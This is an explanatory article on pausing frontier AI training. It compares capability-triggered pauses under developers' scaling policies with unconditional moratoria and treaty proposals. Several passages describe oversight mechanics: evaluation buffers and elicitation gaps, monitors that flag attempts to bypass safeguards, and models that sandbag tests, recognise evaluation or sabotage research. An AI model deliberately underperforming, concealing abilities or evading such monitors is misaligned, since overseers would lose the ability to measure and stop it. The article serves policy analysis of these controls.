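# Pausing frontier AI training: stops triggered by tests compared with unconditional moratoria

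## The two proposals and how the dispute began

A pause on frontier AI training is a deliberate halt to training models that would match or exceed the most capable ones so far. Two versions of the idea have competed since 2023. Under a conditional pause, developers keep training until a specified condition is met, usually a test result showing that a model has a dangerous ability they lack safeguards for. Under an unconditional moratorium, all training above a fixed threshold stops regardless of test results, either for a set period or until the ban is lifted. Most advocates of either proposal think advanced AI could do catastrophic harm, but they disagree about what should trigger a stop and how extensive a stop is achievable.

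A model such as OpenAI's GPT-4 consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training program adjusts repeatedly until the model predicts text well. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, so only a handful of companies can do it. Nobody can tell what a model can do from its finished weights alone, so developers have to find out by testing it.

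A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen, or copying itself onto rented computers and earning the money to keep paying for them. The score depends partly on elicitation, which is the testers' effort to draw out the model's best performance. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a policy requires stronger safeguards or a stop. Anthropic (2023), the developer of the Claude models, set one of its first thresholds at a 50% success rate across a list of autonomous replication tasks.

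### The letter of March 2023

The dispute took shape with *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 immediately and for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all the key actors, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, subject to outside audit and strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue. The letter had 27,565 signatures by early May, including those of the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and of Elon Musk. FLI later counted 31,810.

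The letter did not define "more powerful than GPT-4". In the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days after the letter's date, FLI's staff proposed the total computation used in a training run as a proxy for power, so that a pause could cover every run above some threshold. This proxy matters for what came later because an inspector can in principle count computation before anyone knows what the model can do. The staff also conceded that the regulators, audits and liability rules they wanted would take longer than six months to set up. They saw the pause as a way to start that work, and cited the precedent of biologists who halted recombinant DNA experiments and then met at Asilomar in 1975 to agree on rules for resuming them.

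The companies did not agree to a pause. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, declined to commit to one (Mollman, *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development*, 2023). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, objected that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause" (Fortune, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, 2023). He also said that OpenAI was nowhere near GPT-5, and in May he told a US Senate hearing that it had no plans to train the model in the next six months (The Decoder, *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*, 2023).

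That last statement makes the episode a somewhat weaker test. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about the future of AI, had pointed out when the letter appeared that OpenAI might well be the only lab able to obey or defy it, since hardly anyone else could train a model larger than GPT-4 within six months. OpenAI, the one company the limit probably affected, had no plan to cross it during that period and still made no promise not to. The events of 2023 are therefore weak evidence about whether a developer would stop when it had something to lose by stopping.

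People who wanted more than a six-month pause criticised the letter, as did people who wanted less. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards smarter-than-human AI as a threat to human survival, wrote in TIME that six months would be better than nothing, but that he had not signed because the letter asked for too little. MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, did sign. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, called the letter "virtue signaling" and thought that, by publishing it, the organisers had lost the attention of the developers they needed to persuade. Other critics accused the signatories of exaggerating what current models could do. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reports both complaints but credits the organisers with shifting the debate: by September, voters were telling pollsters about their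 fears, the White House had obtained voluntary safety commitments from technology companies, and the British government was preparing a summit on frontier AI. In May, Altman and other industry leaders who had not signed the letter had also signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war but did not commit them to any particular action.

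As the six months ran out, FLI turned to regulation. It asked for the registration of large stocks of computing power, for audits, and for licences that a developer could obtain only by proving its system safe. In FLI's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, complained that the companies were "unable or unwilling to say when or even how such a slowdown might occur". His statement appeared on 21 September, two days after one company had published an answer.

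### Responsible scaling

The idea of asking for tests instead of a pause is as old as the letter. Planned Obsolescence preferred ongoing commitments to have outsiders audit each new generation of models for dangerous capabilities, arguing that pauses are hard to enforce. The same post also favoured slowing AI development immediately.

ARC Evals, a nonprofit that tests AI models and is now called METR, developed the idea into a template. Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) defines an RSP as a developer's statement of which capabilities it can handle safely with its present protections, and of the conditions under which it would be too dangerous to continue. Under the template, a good policy has five parts. The developer describes the observations that would show danger (limits), the measures it relies on (protections) and how it will catch early warnings (evaluation). It also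 says whether it is ready to pause if protections cannot keep up (response), and how outsiders can tell that it is keeping its promises (accountability).

METR's example of biological weapons shows how the parts work together. Suppose a model can walk a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work. The developer then needs to make sure that no user can get such help from it, and that nobody can steal the weights and remove the restrictions. If it cannot prevent misuse by users, it must not release the model, even to its own staff. If it cannot prevent theft, it must secure the weights as well as it can and build no further models with that ability until its security has improved. METR added that some abilities, such as the potential to cause human extinction, would require protections so far out of reach that a policy might commit the developer to an indefinite pause.

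Anthropic was the first company to publish such a policy, and version 1.0 took effect on 19 September 2023. It sorts models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. According to Anthropic's announcement (2023), ASL-1 covers systems that pose no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess. ASL-2 covers models with early signs of dangerous abilities that are still too unreliable to be useful, and Anthropic placed its own models of the time there. A model reaches ASL-3 when it substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or shows low-level autonomy. Each level brings stricter rules for security and release, and Anthropic promised to pause scaling, or delay release, whenever its ability to build stronger models exceeded its ability to meet those rules. In *Responsible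 Capability Scaling*, a submission to the British government, Anthropic called this promise perhaps the most notable part of the policy. The company hoped that commercial pressure would then encourage safety work, since solving a safety problem would allow the next round of training.

The 2023 policy's obvious weakness was that Anthropic had not defined ASL-4, the level at which the worst dangers might begin. It promised only to do so before training its first ASL-3 model, and compared the process to "building the airplane while flying it". The policy therefore contained a fairly concrete condition for the next step and a promise to write the later ones in time. Other developers later published policies of the same type under other names (AISafety.info, *What are responsible scaling policies (RSPs)?*), and Anthropic replaced its own with version 3.0 in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

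### The range of options and who stands where

People debating a pause in 2023 considered five broad policies. The most permissive is full speed, where developers scale up as fast as they can and test only when testing doesn't slow them down. Iterative deployment treats AI like most other new technologies. Developers release a system, watch for harm, fix what they can and withdraw the system if they must. A conditional pause is stricter because it can stop a model before any harm has occurred. A temporary unconditional pause bans training above a fixed amount of computation. Because better algorithms let developers do more with less computation, the regulator has to keep lowering the limit until another arrangement replaces the ban or someone defies it. A permanent pause would also forbid work on new architectures, training methods and AI chips.

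METR and Anthropic developed the conditional pause, and Evan Hubinger argued for it most bluntly. Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped to draft its responsible scaling policy (RSP), argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) that anyone who wants a pause must have some condition in mind for ending it, and might as well ask for that condition to go into an RSP. Anyone without such a condition wants a stop, which he thought unrealistic for the time being because it asks companies to give up value they already have. He wanted governments to turn the companies' promises into law. He thought careful testers could establish what a model could do if it tried, but nobody yet knew how to test reliably what it would try to do. Supporters of a moratorium could use this against his plan, which depends on somebody solving that problem before models become able to seize control.

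Hubinger's complaint that pause campaigners had no concrete policy soon stopped being true. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft from that November, sets out a worldwide moratorium on training above a given amount of computation. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) called for a halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4 until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. It argued that individual countries should start at once, but that the pause had to become global because no country could be expected to hold out for long alone. The February 2025 version of its proposal (PauseAI, 2025) replaced the reference to GPT-4 with "the most powerful general AI systems", which illustrates how quickly a threshold tied to a particular model goes out of date.

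MIRI comes closest to proposing a permanent halt. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) draws on MIRI's research to call for a treaty under which an international body would monitor AI development, enforce a ban on large training runs and restrict research. Even this halt is not strictly permanent, since one of its purposes is to gain time to work out how to build AI safely. PauseAI's demand also has a condition for ending. These proposals are unconditional in how they begin, because they would stop training without waiting for the kind of test result that an RSP requires. Training would then stay stopped until somebody gave a good enough reason to resume.

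The two camps overlap. Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, had spent months helping to get RSPs adopted when he wrote *We're Not Ready* (2023). He disclosed there that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in the company through her. He estimated a 10% to 90% risk that misaligned AI, meaning AI with aims its makers did not intend, would run the world if developers built very advanced systems soon and on the current path. He wrote that if everyone shared his views, there would be a global pause backed by regulation, covering chips and algorithms as well as large training runs. He supported RSPs because few people shared those views. Someone who thinks the danger is remote can still agree to stop if a particular warning sign appears, and the parties can add other signs later.

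Karnofsky worried that campaigning for a global pause might produce a partial one instead. He thought a US law against training runs beyond the current state of the art would probably do good if it had broad public support, even if enforcement was weak at first. He expected an executive order to do harm if it was patchily enforced, had no effect on chips or algorithms, and would probably be cancelled by the next president. He held both opinions with little confidence.

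Paul Christiano, whom METR credits with much of the intellectual content of RSPs, took a similar line that autumn. He thought a durable, enforced global pause that included hardware would reduce risk more than RSPs could, but that it would be costly and very hard to bring about, and he did not want it to be the only option. METR revised its text in October 2023 after readers worried that it seemed to present conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate global pause, if one were achievable. Christiano and METR disagree with PauseAI largely about whether such a pause is politically achievable. Hubinger's disagreement goes somewhat deeper, because he also thought a stop tied to demonstrated risk would be easier to justify.

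### What has to be compared

The choice between the two kinds of pause depends on how credible, feasible and robust each one is. A pause is credible if the people who promised to stop will do so even when they have a lot to lose by stopping. It is feasible if enough companies and governments would accept it and could check on one another. It is robust if it still protects people when the tests fail to detect a danger. The conditional pause has an obvious initial advantage in feasibility, because nobody has to give up anything today. A moratorium has an initial advantage in robustness, because it does not depend on a test to detect danger. METR admitted from the outset that nobody could be sure of building tests that reliably catch the early signs of danger without constant false alarms.

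In December 2026 the heads of the leading companies are proposing conditional limits on AI. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with proof of adequate safeguards required before developers cross each successive threshold, as reported in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Hours earlier Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for a law that would let public agencies or licensed testers block the training or release of a model. He also proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor. The 2023 policies contained no fixed delay of this kind. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, the main difference is that OpenAI would leave decisions to an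 agreement among the labs, while Amodei would leave them to the law. Both companies have also voluntarily held back some training this year. Neither proposes the general halt that PauseAI and MIRI were still asking for in 2025.

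## How a test result becomes an order to stop

The limits that Altman and Amodei proposed in November 2026 can only work if somebody turns a measurement of a model into a decision to stop work on it. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, is still the best example of how this might happen, because it set out the whole procedure in advance and included numbers. Later versions of the policy kept much of the procedure but dropped most of the numbers.

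### The procedure of 2023

The procedure began with a written threshold. Anthropic treated a model as ASL-3 if it already had the dangerous abilities, or if someone could add them for less than 1% of what the model had cost to train. Anthropic included the second condition to account for theft. A thief with a copy of the weights could remove the model's habit of refusing dangerous requests by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little more on chosen examples, so Anthropic ignored refusals when it judged what a model could do.

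Anthropic then designed tests to give warning at somewhat lower levels of ability than the ones it feared. Testers could begin with a test that took little work, such as a multiple-choice exam, and move on to laborious ones only if the model did well. They had to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and also every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. Effective compute is the amount of computation a developer would have needed to reach the same ability with the old methods. If a better algorithm halves the computation needed for a given ability, the same amount of actual computation counts as twice as much effective compute.

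Anthropic told testers to elicit a model's abilities with techniques close to the best the company had. They had to make sure that refusals did not hide an ability, and to fine-tune partly trained models before testing them. Anthropic conceded that nobody could yet determine the true upper limit of what a model can do.

If a model crossed the warning line and the safeguards for the next level were ready, Anthropic would switch them on and continue training. If the safeguards were not ready, it would pause training and work out whether the test had been too cautious. If it had, staff would write new tests, amend the policy and resume training. If the model was close to the danger line, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined the next safety level and put in place its containment measures, mainly protections against theft. If the model had already passed the danger line, Anthropic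 would lock down the weights at once and call in the chief executive and others to decide whether to delete them.

A positive test therefore led to a pause for analysis, which could end with the company deciding that the test was wrong. Anthropic's board had to approve any change to the policy, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company. Anthropic also promised to plan its finances so it could afford a pause. Regulators and outside auditors had no vote in the procedure.

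### How much room the buffer left

Anthropic expected that it might overshoot its thresholds, because developers train models in discrete sizes and serious tests take a long time. It therefore aimed to set the warning threshold at one-sixth of the effective compute expected at the danger threshold. The testing interval was only a fourfold increase in effective compute, so the next test should always come before a model reached the danger threshold.

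Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute. The warning line then lies at 100 units. A model just under 100 units passes the test, so training continues until the next test at just under 400 units, which triggers the warning. The model would still need about 1.5 times as much effective compute to become dangerous.

This assumes that the testers see everything the model can do. If weak elicitation makes a model look as if it had half its real effective compute, the warning comes at 200 units instead of 100. A model just under 200 passes and reaches almost 800 by the next test. If testers underestimate effective compute by a factor of *k*, the remaining margin is 1.5/*k*, so the design fails once *k* exceeds 1.5.

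How long the margin lasts depends on how fast effective compute grows. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the example of a year in which a threefold increase in computation and a threefold improvement in algorithms raise effective compute ninefold. At that illustrative rate, an increase by a factor *f* takes 12 × ln *f* / ln 9 months. The sixfold buffer would last 9.8 months, the fourfold interval 7.6 months and the remaining factor of 1.5 2.2 months.

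| Factor that testers miss | Effective compute at the next test, relative to the danger line | Time past the danger line before the next test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (nothing missed) | 0.67 | none, with 2.2 months to spare |
| 1.5 | 1.00 | none, with nothing to spare |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.6 months |
| 3 | 2.00 | 3.8 months |
| 6 | 4.00 | 7.6 months |

The margin also had to cover the time spent on testing, since Anthropic planned to continue training during it. In 2024 it aimed to complete the tests and reach a decision in about a month. At ninefold annual growth, a month uses up a factor of 1.2 of the margin, which leaves a factor of about 1.25 for mistakes in elicitation.

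The three-month rule gave more protection than the fourfold rule at this pace. Effective compute grows only 1.7-fold in three months, so a developer who ran the complete tests that often could miss a factor of nearly 3.5 before a model crossed the danger line. But ninefold annual growth is the pace between model generations, and computation can grow much faster within a single run. A 90-day run at a steady speed increases its total computation 1.5-fold in the final 30 days.

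Critics also doubted that abilities grow smoothly enough for any buffer of this kind to work. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* points to in-context learning, a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its instructions, which emerged fully over a fivefold increase in computation. It concludes that a dangerous change could happen within a threefold increase or less, between two of Anthropic's tests. OpenAI's first framework required tests at every doubling of effective compute, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the draft. Combined with a sixfold buffer, that interval would leave a margin of 3 instead of 1.5. More frequent testing would limit the overshoot, but the buffer could still fail to give a warning. If an ability appears entirely within a threefold increase, a model with a sixth of the dangerous amount of effective compute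 shows no sign of it for a test to detect.

The sixfold buffer was more of an aim than a measured quantity. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic reported that it had not explicitly designed the tests in one domain to establish the buffer, because its techniques could not predict one with confidence. Some tests also lacked basic elicitation, such as letting a model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought it unlikely that the testers had missed much, and judged the risk minimal while abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale. That may well have been right for the models of 2024. But the scheme's safety depended on the size of the buffer relative to how much the testers were missing, and nobody had measured either.

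### Why Anthropic gave up fixed tests

The second version of the policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), took effect that October. It kept fourfold growth in effective compute as the signal for a full round of tests, but lengthened the calendar interval from three months to six and dropped both the sixfold buffer and the tests specified in advance. Anthropic explained that tests specified in advance might miss new risks or be too conservative, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. It also said that testing every three months had forced teams to put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones, and that the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be.

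The same revision changed what would happen if a model passed the autonomous replication tasks. Passing would now lead to more testing and faster preparation of safeguards, because Anthropic had decided that the abilities the tasks measured did not require ASL-3 protections. This supports the case for flexibility, since the original rule could have halted training for what Anthropic later considered a poor reason. It is also an early example of a company changing a limit it had set for itself.

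Anthropic replaced the fixed tests with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each threshold. Staff had to identify the most likely ways the model could cause serious harm and run tests that gave strong evidence it lacked the necessary skills. They had to show that someone with the resources of a realistic attacker could not elicit those skills from a version of the model without safety training. They also had to forecast informally how much the results would improve with more training before the next round of tests.

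In 2024, Anthropic shifted the burden of proof. Under its 2023 procedure, training continued unless a test showed that the model had crossed a threshold. From 2024, staff had to show that the model was still below the threshold. If they could not, Anthropic would act as though the model had crossed it, even if no test had shown that it had. A developer that followed this rule strictly would be better protected against weak tests, because it would treat a doubtful result as a reason to assume the threshold had been crossed.

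However, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, judged the case. The board and the Trust did not make the decision to deploy, but would hear of it before deployment went ahead. An outsider with access to the model can check fairly easily whether it completes half of a fixed list of tasks, but checking whether a company has made a "compelling case" takes much more knowledge and leaves more room for disagreement.

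Crossing the threshold did not automatically stop training either. The same two officers could approve interim measures that gave equal assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network. If no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights, which it expected to do only rarely. It would not train another model of equal or greater ability until its protections against theft met the higher standard. Training could continue before its protections against misuse by customers were ready.

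Anthropic had borrowed partly from the safety case, a method engineers use in industries where failure can kill people. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to decisions about development, including training and fine-tuning, as well as release. If a developer needs an accepted safety case before it trains, lacking a good argument is enough to keep training stopped.

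Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, introduced in February 2026, relies even more heavily on arguments. For each threshold, it recommends that a developer make a "strong argument" about the remaining risk. For example, if a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons, the developer should argue strongly that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe with it. Anthropic says it chose this wording because it cannot yet specify which tests will show that a future model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. It also says it found fixed lists of controls for future models too rigid.

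Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of what makes an argument good. It thinks third parties should ultimately decide which companies must make such arguments and whether the arguments are adequate. The law that Amodei called for in November fits this view. For now, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry make the strong argument, but it has not promised to do so alone.

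In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has dropped its commitment to make an affirmative case at its AI research threshold. They add that the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause. A vaguer threshold strengthens that incentive by leaving the company more room to decide that a model falls just short.

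### Rewording the AI research threshold

The threshold for AI research is the hardest to word. Models that can do the work of AI researchers might speed up the development of their own successors, which would bring other dangers sooner and leave less time for testing. In October 2024 Anthropic set the threshold at a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, or could dramatically accelerate the growth of effective compute. It also set an easier test, treating a model as below the threshold if it could not do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Once models could do those tasks, the company would have to test for the threshold itself.

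In March 2025 Anthropic set separate thresholds for a model that could do the work of an entry-level researcher and one that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. On 10 February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower, entry-level threshold, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Partly for that reason, it had begun writing separate reports on the risk that its newest models would sabotage its work. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy removed the entry-level threshold. Williams and Freund describe the only remaining threshold as a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

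Anthropic had to clarify the new wording within weeks. "Doubling the rate of progress" could mean that AI systems improved twice as fast or that researchers became twice as productive. In April Anthropic specified that it meant the rate at which AI systems improved. The difference matters because doubling research effort does not necessarily double progress.

In July 2026 Anthropic revised the threshold again. A model now crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times their cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace at which AI capabilities improve, and automated research is plausibly responsible for much of the increase. The new pace must be double both the pace Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest pace over at least three generations of models before AI contributed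 much to the research. In Anthropic's example, a field that had been growing ninefold a year would have to grow about 81-fold a year.

The July revision clarified that the acceleration condition is not met when AI only offsets a slowdown. Suppose a chip shortage would cut growth in effective compute to threefold a year if people did all the research, but AI systems bring it back to ninefold. They have doubled the rate of progress compared with people working alone, since two years of threefold growth make ninefold growth. But progress is no faster than it was before the shortage, so the condition is not met. Anthropic reasons that the trend might simply continue in such a case, but it wants the threshold to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement. The distinction is sensible, but it means AI could take over a large part of AI research without setting off the acceleration trigger.

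The acceleration condition is also hard to describe as a test of a model. Anthropic has to estimate how fast AI is improving, choose the right historical period to compare it with, and judge how much of the difference is due to automation. An expected doubling counts, so the company need not wait for a year of data, but an expectation is easier to dispute than a score. At 81-fold growth, every interval in the 2023 design would be half as long. The factor of 1.5 would last 1.1 months and the whole sixfold buffer 4.9 months. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize" and suggests that earlier, more easily measured thresholds might be sensible. It also warns that AI systems may by then be doing much of the research behind the risk assessment, which could make some of the evidence suspect.

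### What has to stop under the present policies

An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that all three company policies it compared set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were inadequate. The companies' current policies differ a good deal in how much they halt and when.

Under the policy that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic's commitment to delay depends on its competitors' position as well as a model's abilities. Anthropic will delay development and deployment if it has built, or is about to build, a model that crosses the AI research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. The delay will last until Anthropic has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes that it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such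 models can also make strong arguments that the risk is contained, it will delay as needed to match their precautions. In other circumstances, it promises only to "strongly consider" a pause. In February, it dropped its broader promise to pause.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the decision. If their reasoning depends heavily on the claim that other companies' models pose the risk anyway, the board and the Trust must also approve the decision. The supporting analysis may come after the decision. Anthropic has up to 30 days to publish its analysis after it determines that a model used only inside the company could pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than those it has already analysed in public.

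OpenAI separates release from development more clearly. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two capability levels, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. A model at the Critical level could open up new routes to severe harm, and also needs safeguards during development. The High level can therefore delay a release while training continues, and only the Critical level adds requirements during training. OpenAI will track a risk this way only if it is measurable and meets other criteria. In 2025 it still listed sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, as a subject for research.

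OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework remained the foundation of its approach. It wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new laws. The risk assessment in that document applies to models OpenAI has released and only in some cases to those it uses internally. The company has since tightened its rules for internal use. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release. A Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

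OpenAI also has a much quicker stop for single activities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes automated monitors that look for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to bypass safeguards. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary is false. A central control can then stop further output from a research job within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. Because the trigger is what a model does during training or testing, this stop can work even if nobody has measured the relevant ability. But it works only after the model has started to misbehave and a monitor has detected it.

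Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework pairs its alert thresholds with a response plan. *All the lab's AI safety plans* quotes its rule that "appropriate corporate governance bodies" will review and approve the plan once a model reaches a threshold. These may include the company's AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council. The rule doesn't specify whether training, internal use or release has to stop, which is left to the plan.

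### Safety cases for training runs

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". It doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and unexpected behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

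OpenAI's guidelines describe in unusual detail who can stop a run. 卜淑情 (Bu Shuqing), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, reports that a written safety case has to cover how training avoids rewarding bad behaviour, how the developer confines the model, and how it monitors the run. A member of another team then writes a dissenting report that challenges the case and independently estimates the risk, and the training team has to answer it. The case goes to senior leaders such as the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. The run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. If somebody finds a new problem that could invalidate the case, such as a security hole, a plan for pausing all affected runs takes effect immediately.

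The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set levels of this awareness at which a training run must not proceed. Evaluation awareness would then itself be a reason to stop, as well as to distrust other test results.

If OpenAI applied the guidelines strictly, no run could go ahead by default, as under a moratorium, until somebody gave a good enough reason. But the company's own executives would decide what was good enough, one run at a time. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was unsure whether the guidelines would be enough, but thought that full implementation would put the field "miles ahead" of where it stood. OpenAI had only begun to implement them internally, and they apply only to reinforcement learning. A developer could follow them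 completely and still pretrain a larger model, the earlier stage in which it learns to predict text, without making any safety case.

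## What an unconditional moratorium forbids, and what escapes it

A moratorium would forbid any pretraining run above a certain size from the start, even if it has a safety case. Its advocates therefore have to specify in advance which runs are too large, and they have proposed quite different limits.

### Four proposals

The February 2025 version of PauseAI's proposal states its demand in numbers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written for MIRI by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), contains a complete draft treaty with commentary on each article. It defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. In October 2025, tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. *AI 2040*, a scenario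 published in July 2026 by the nonprofit research group AI Futures Project, recommends a slowdown called Plan A.

The table gives computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A model's parameters are mostly its weights. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many academic and professional subjects.

| Proposal | What it forbids | Where the line lies | Whom it binds | What it allows | How long it lasts |
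|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Training general AI systems, unless someone can guarantee their safety | 10²⁵ FLOP, 10¹² parameters, or an expected MMLU score above 86% | All UN member states, though single countries should start now | Narrow AI, and smaller models with an agency's approval | Until people can build such systems safely and control them democratically |
| Scher and colleagues | Large training runs, and research that advances AI towards superintelligence or weakens verification | 10²⁴ FLOP for new models, 10²³ FLOP for further training of existing ones | A coalition led by the US and China, which would put pressure on other states | Running existing models, narrow applications, and smaller training runs | No fixed end, potentially decades |
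| Statement of October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | No line in computation | No named parties | AI work that does not amount to developing superintelligence | Until there is broad scientific consensus on safety, and strong public support |
| AI Futures Project | All new training runs at first, later the practices that governments agree are unsafe | No minimum size during the first pause | The US and China, and through them the rest of the world | Running existing models | A full pause of about two years, with superintelligence delayed to 2040 |

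The October statement has the broadest support and the least detail. It forbids superintelligence, but nobody can tell beforehand which training run would produce it. Scher and colleagues offer their treaty as an example of how such a prohibition could work in practice. They define superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, an ability no inspector could safely test for. The treaty's working articles therefore ban steps that might lead to superintelligence. If someone exceeds the training limits without permission, the parties will assume they were aiming for superintelligence.

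MIRI's treaty also regulates some training runs below its ban. Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train without telling the authorities. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must hand over its code, give supervised access to its data and use only approved methods. American and Chinese inspectors must both agree before the run starts. An international technical body can order a pause if monitoring reveals worrying abilities, so the moratorium includes a conditional pause for runs below the ban. The same body could also allow larger runs for safety evaluations, self-driving cars or medical technology, unless the US or China vetoed them. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* already had two levels in 2023, a Moratorium Threshold for the ban and a Danger Threshold for regulation.

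The ban covers training runs smaller than some that developers have already completed. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using those models, partly because the weights of many of them are public and nobody can recall them. Their precedent for setting a limit below the current maximum is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

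PauseAI's threshold for a ban is ten times higher, but its rules also cover smaller training runs. An international agency would have to approve new runs above a certain size. PauseAI suggests a billion parameters, a thousandth of the size at which the ban begins. *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* explains that the group uses size because developers would have strong reasons to stretch any definition of "narrow" AI. PauseAI still exempts image recognition for diagnosing cancer, so somebody would have to decide which systems qualify for such exemptions.

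Plan A is the hardest of the four to classify because its opening pause is unconditional but a later halt would depend on what AI systems can do. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan aims to slow the arrival of superintelligence until the world is ready, on the view that people cannot prevent it. Semafor describes a pause of a couple of years. The blogger hardlyworking1 writes in *Executive summary* that, after long negotiations, the world then resumes training on condition that all frontier companies publish their algorithms and give others access to their models. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise an interview in which Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, also discusses the later halt. It would begin in the mid-2030s, when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and might continue indefinitely.

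Plan A sets no fixed rule for which training is allowed between its two halts. Governments would see how each company trains its models, and would ban the practices that most nations, weighted by bargaining power, generally agree are unsafe. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an online critique, objects that this is mainly a way of making information public, after which the stronger side gets what it wants. Unlike under a compute cap, a company could not know in advance which training runs it would be allowed to do.

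### Why the line is in computation

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do than how much computation goes into them. They chose computation because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. By contrast, an inspector can work out the size of a planned run from four numbers:

*C* = *N* × *s* × *u* × *t*

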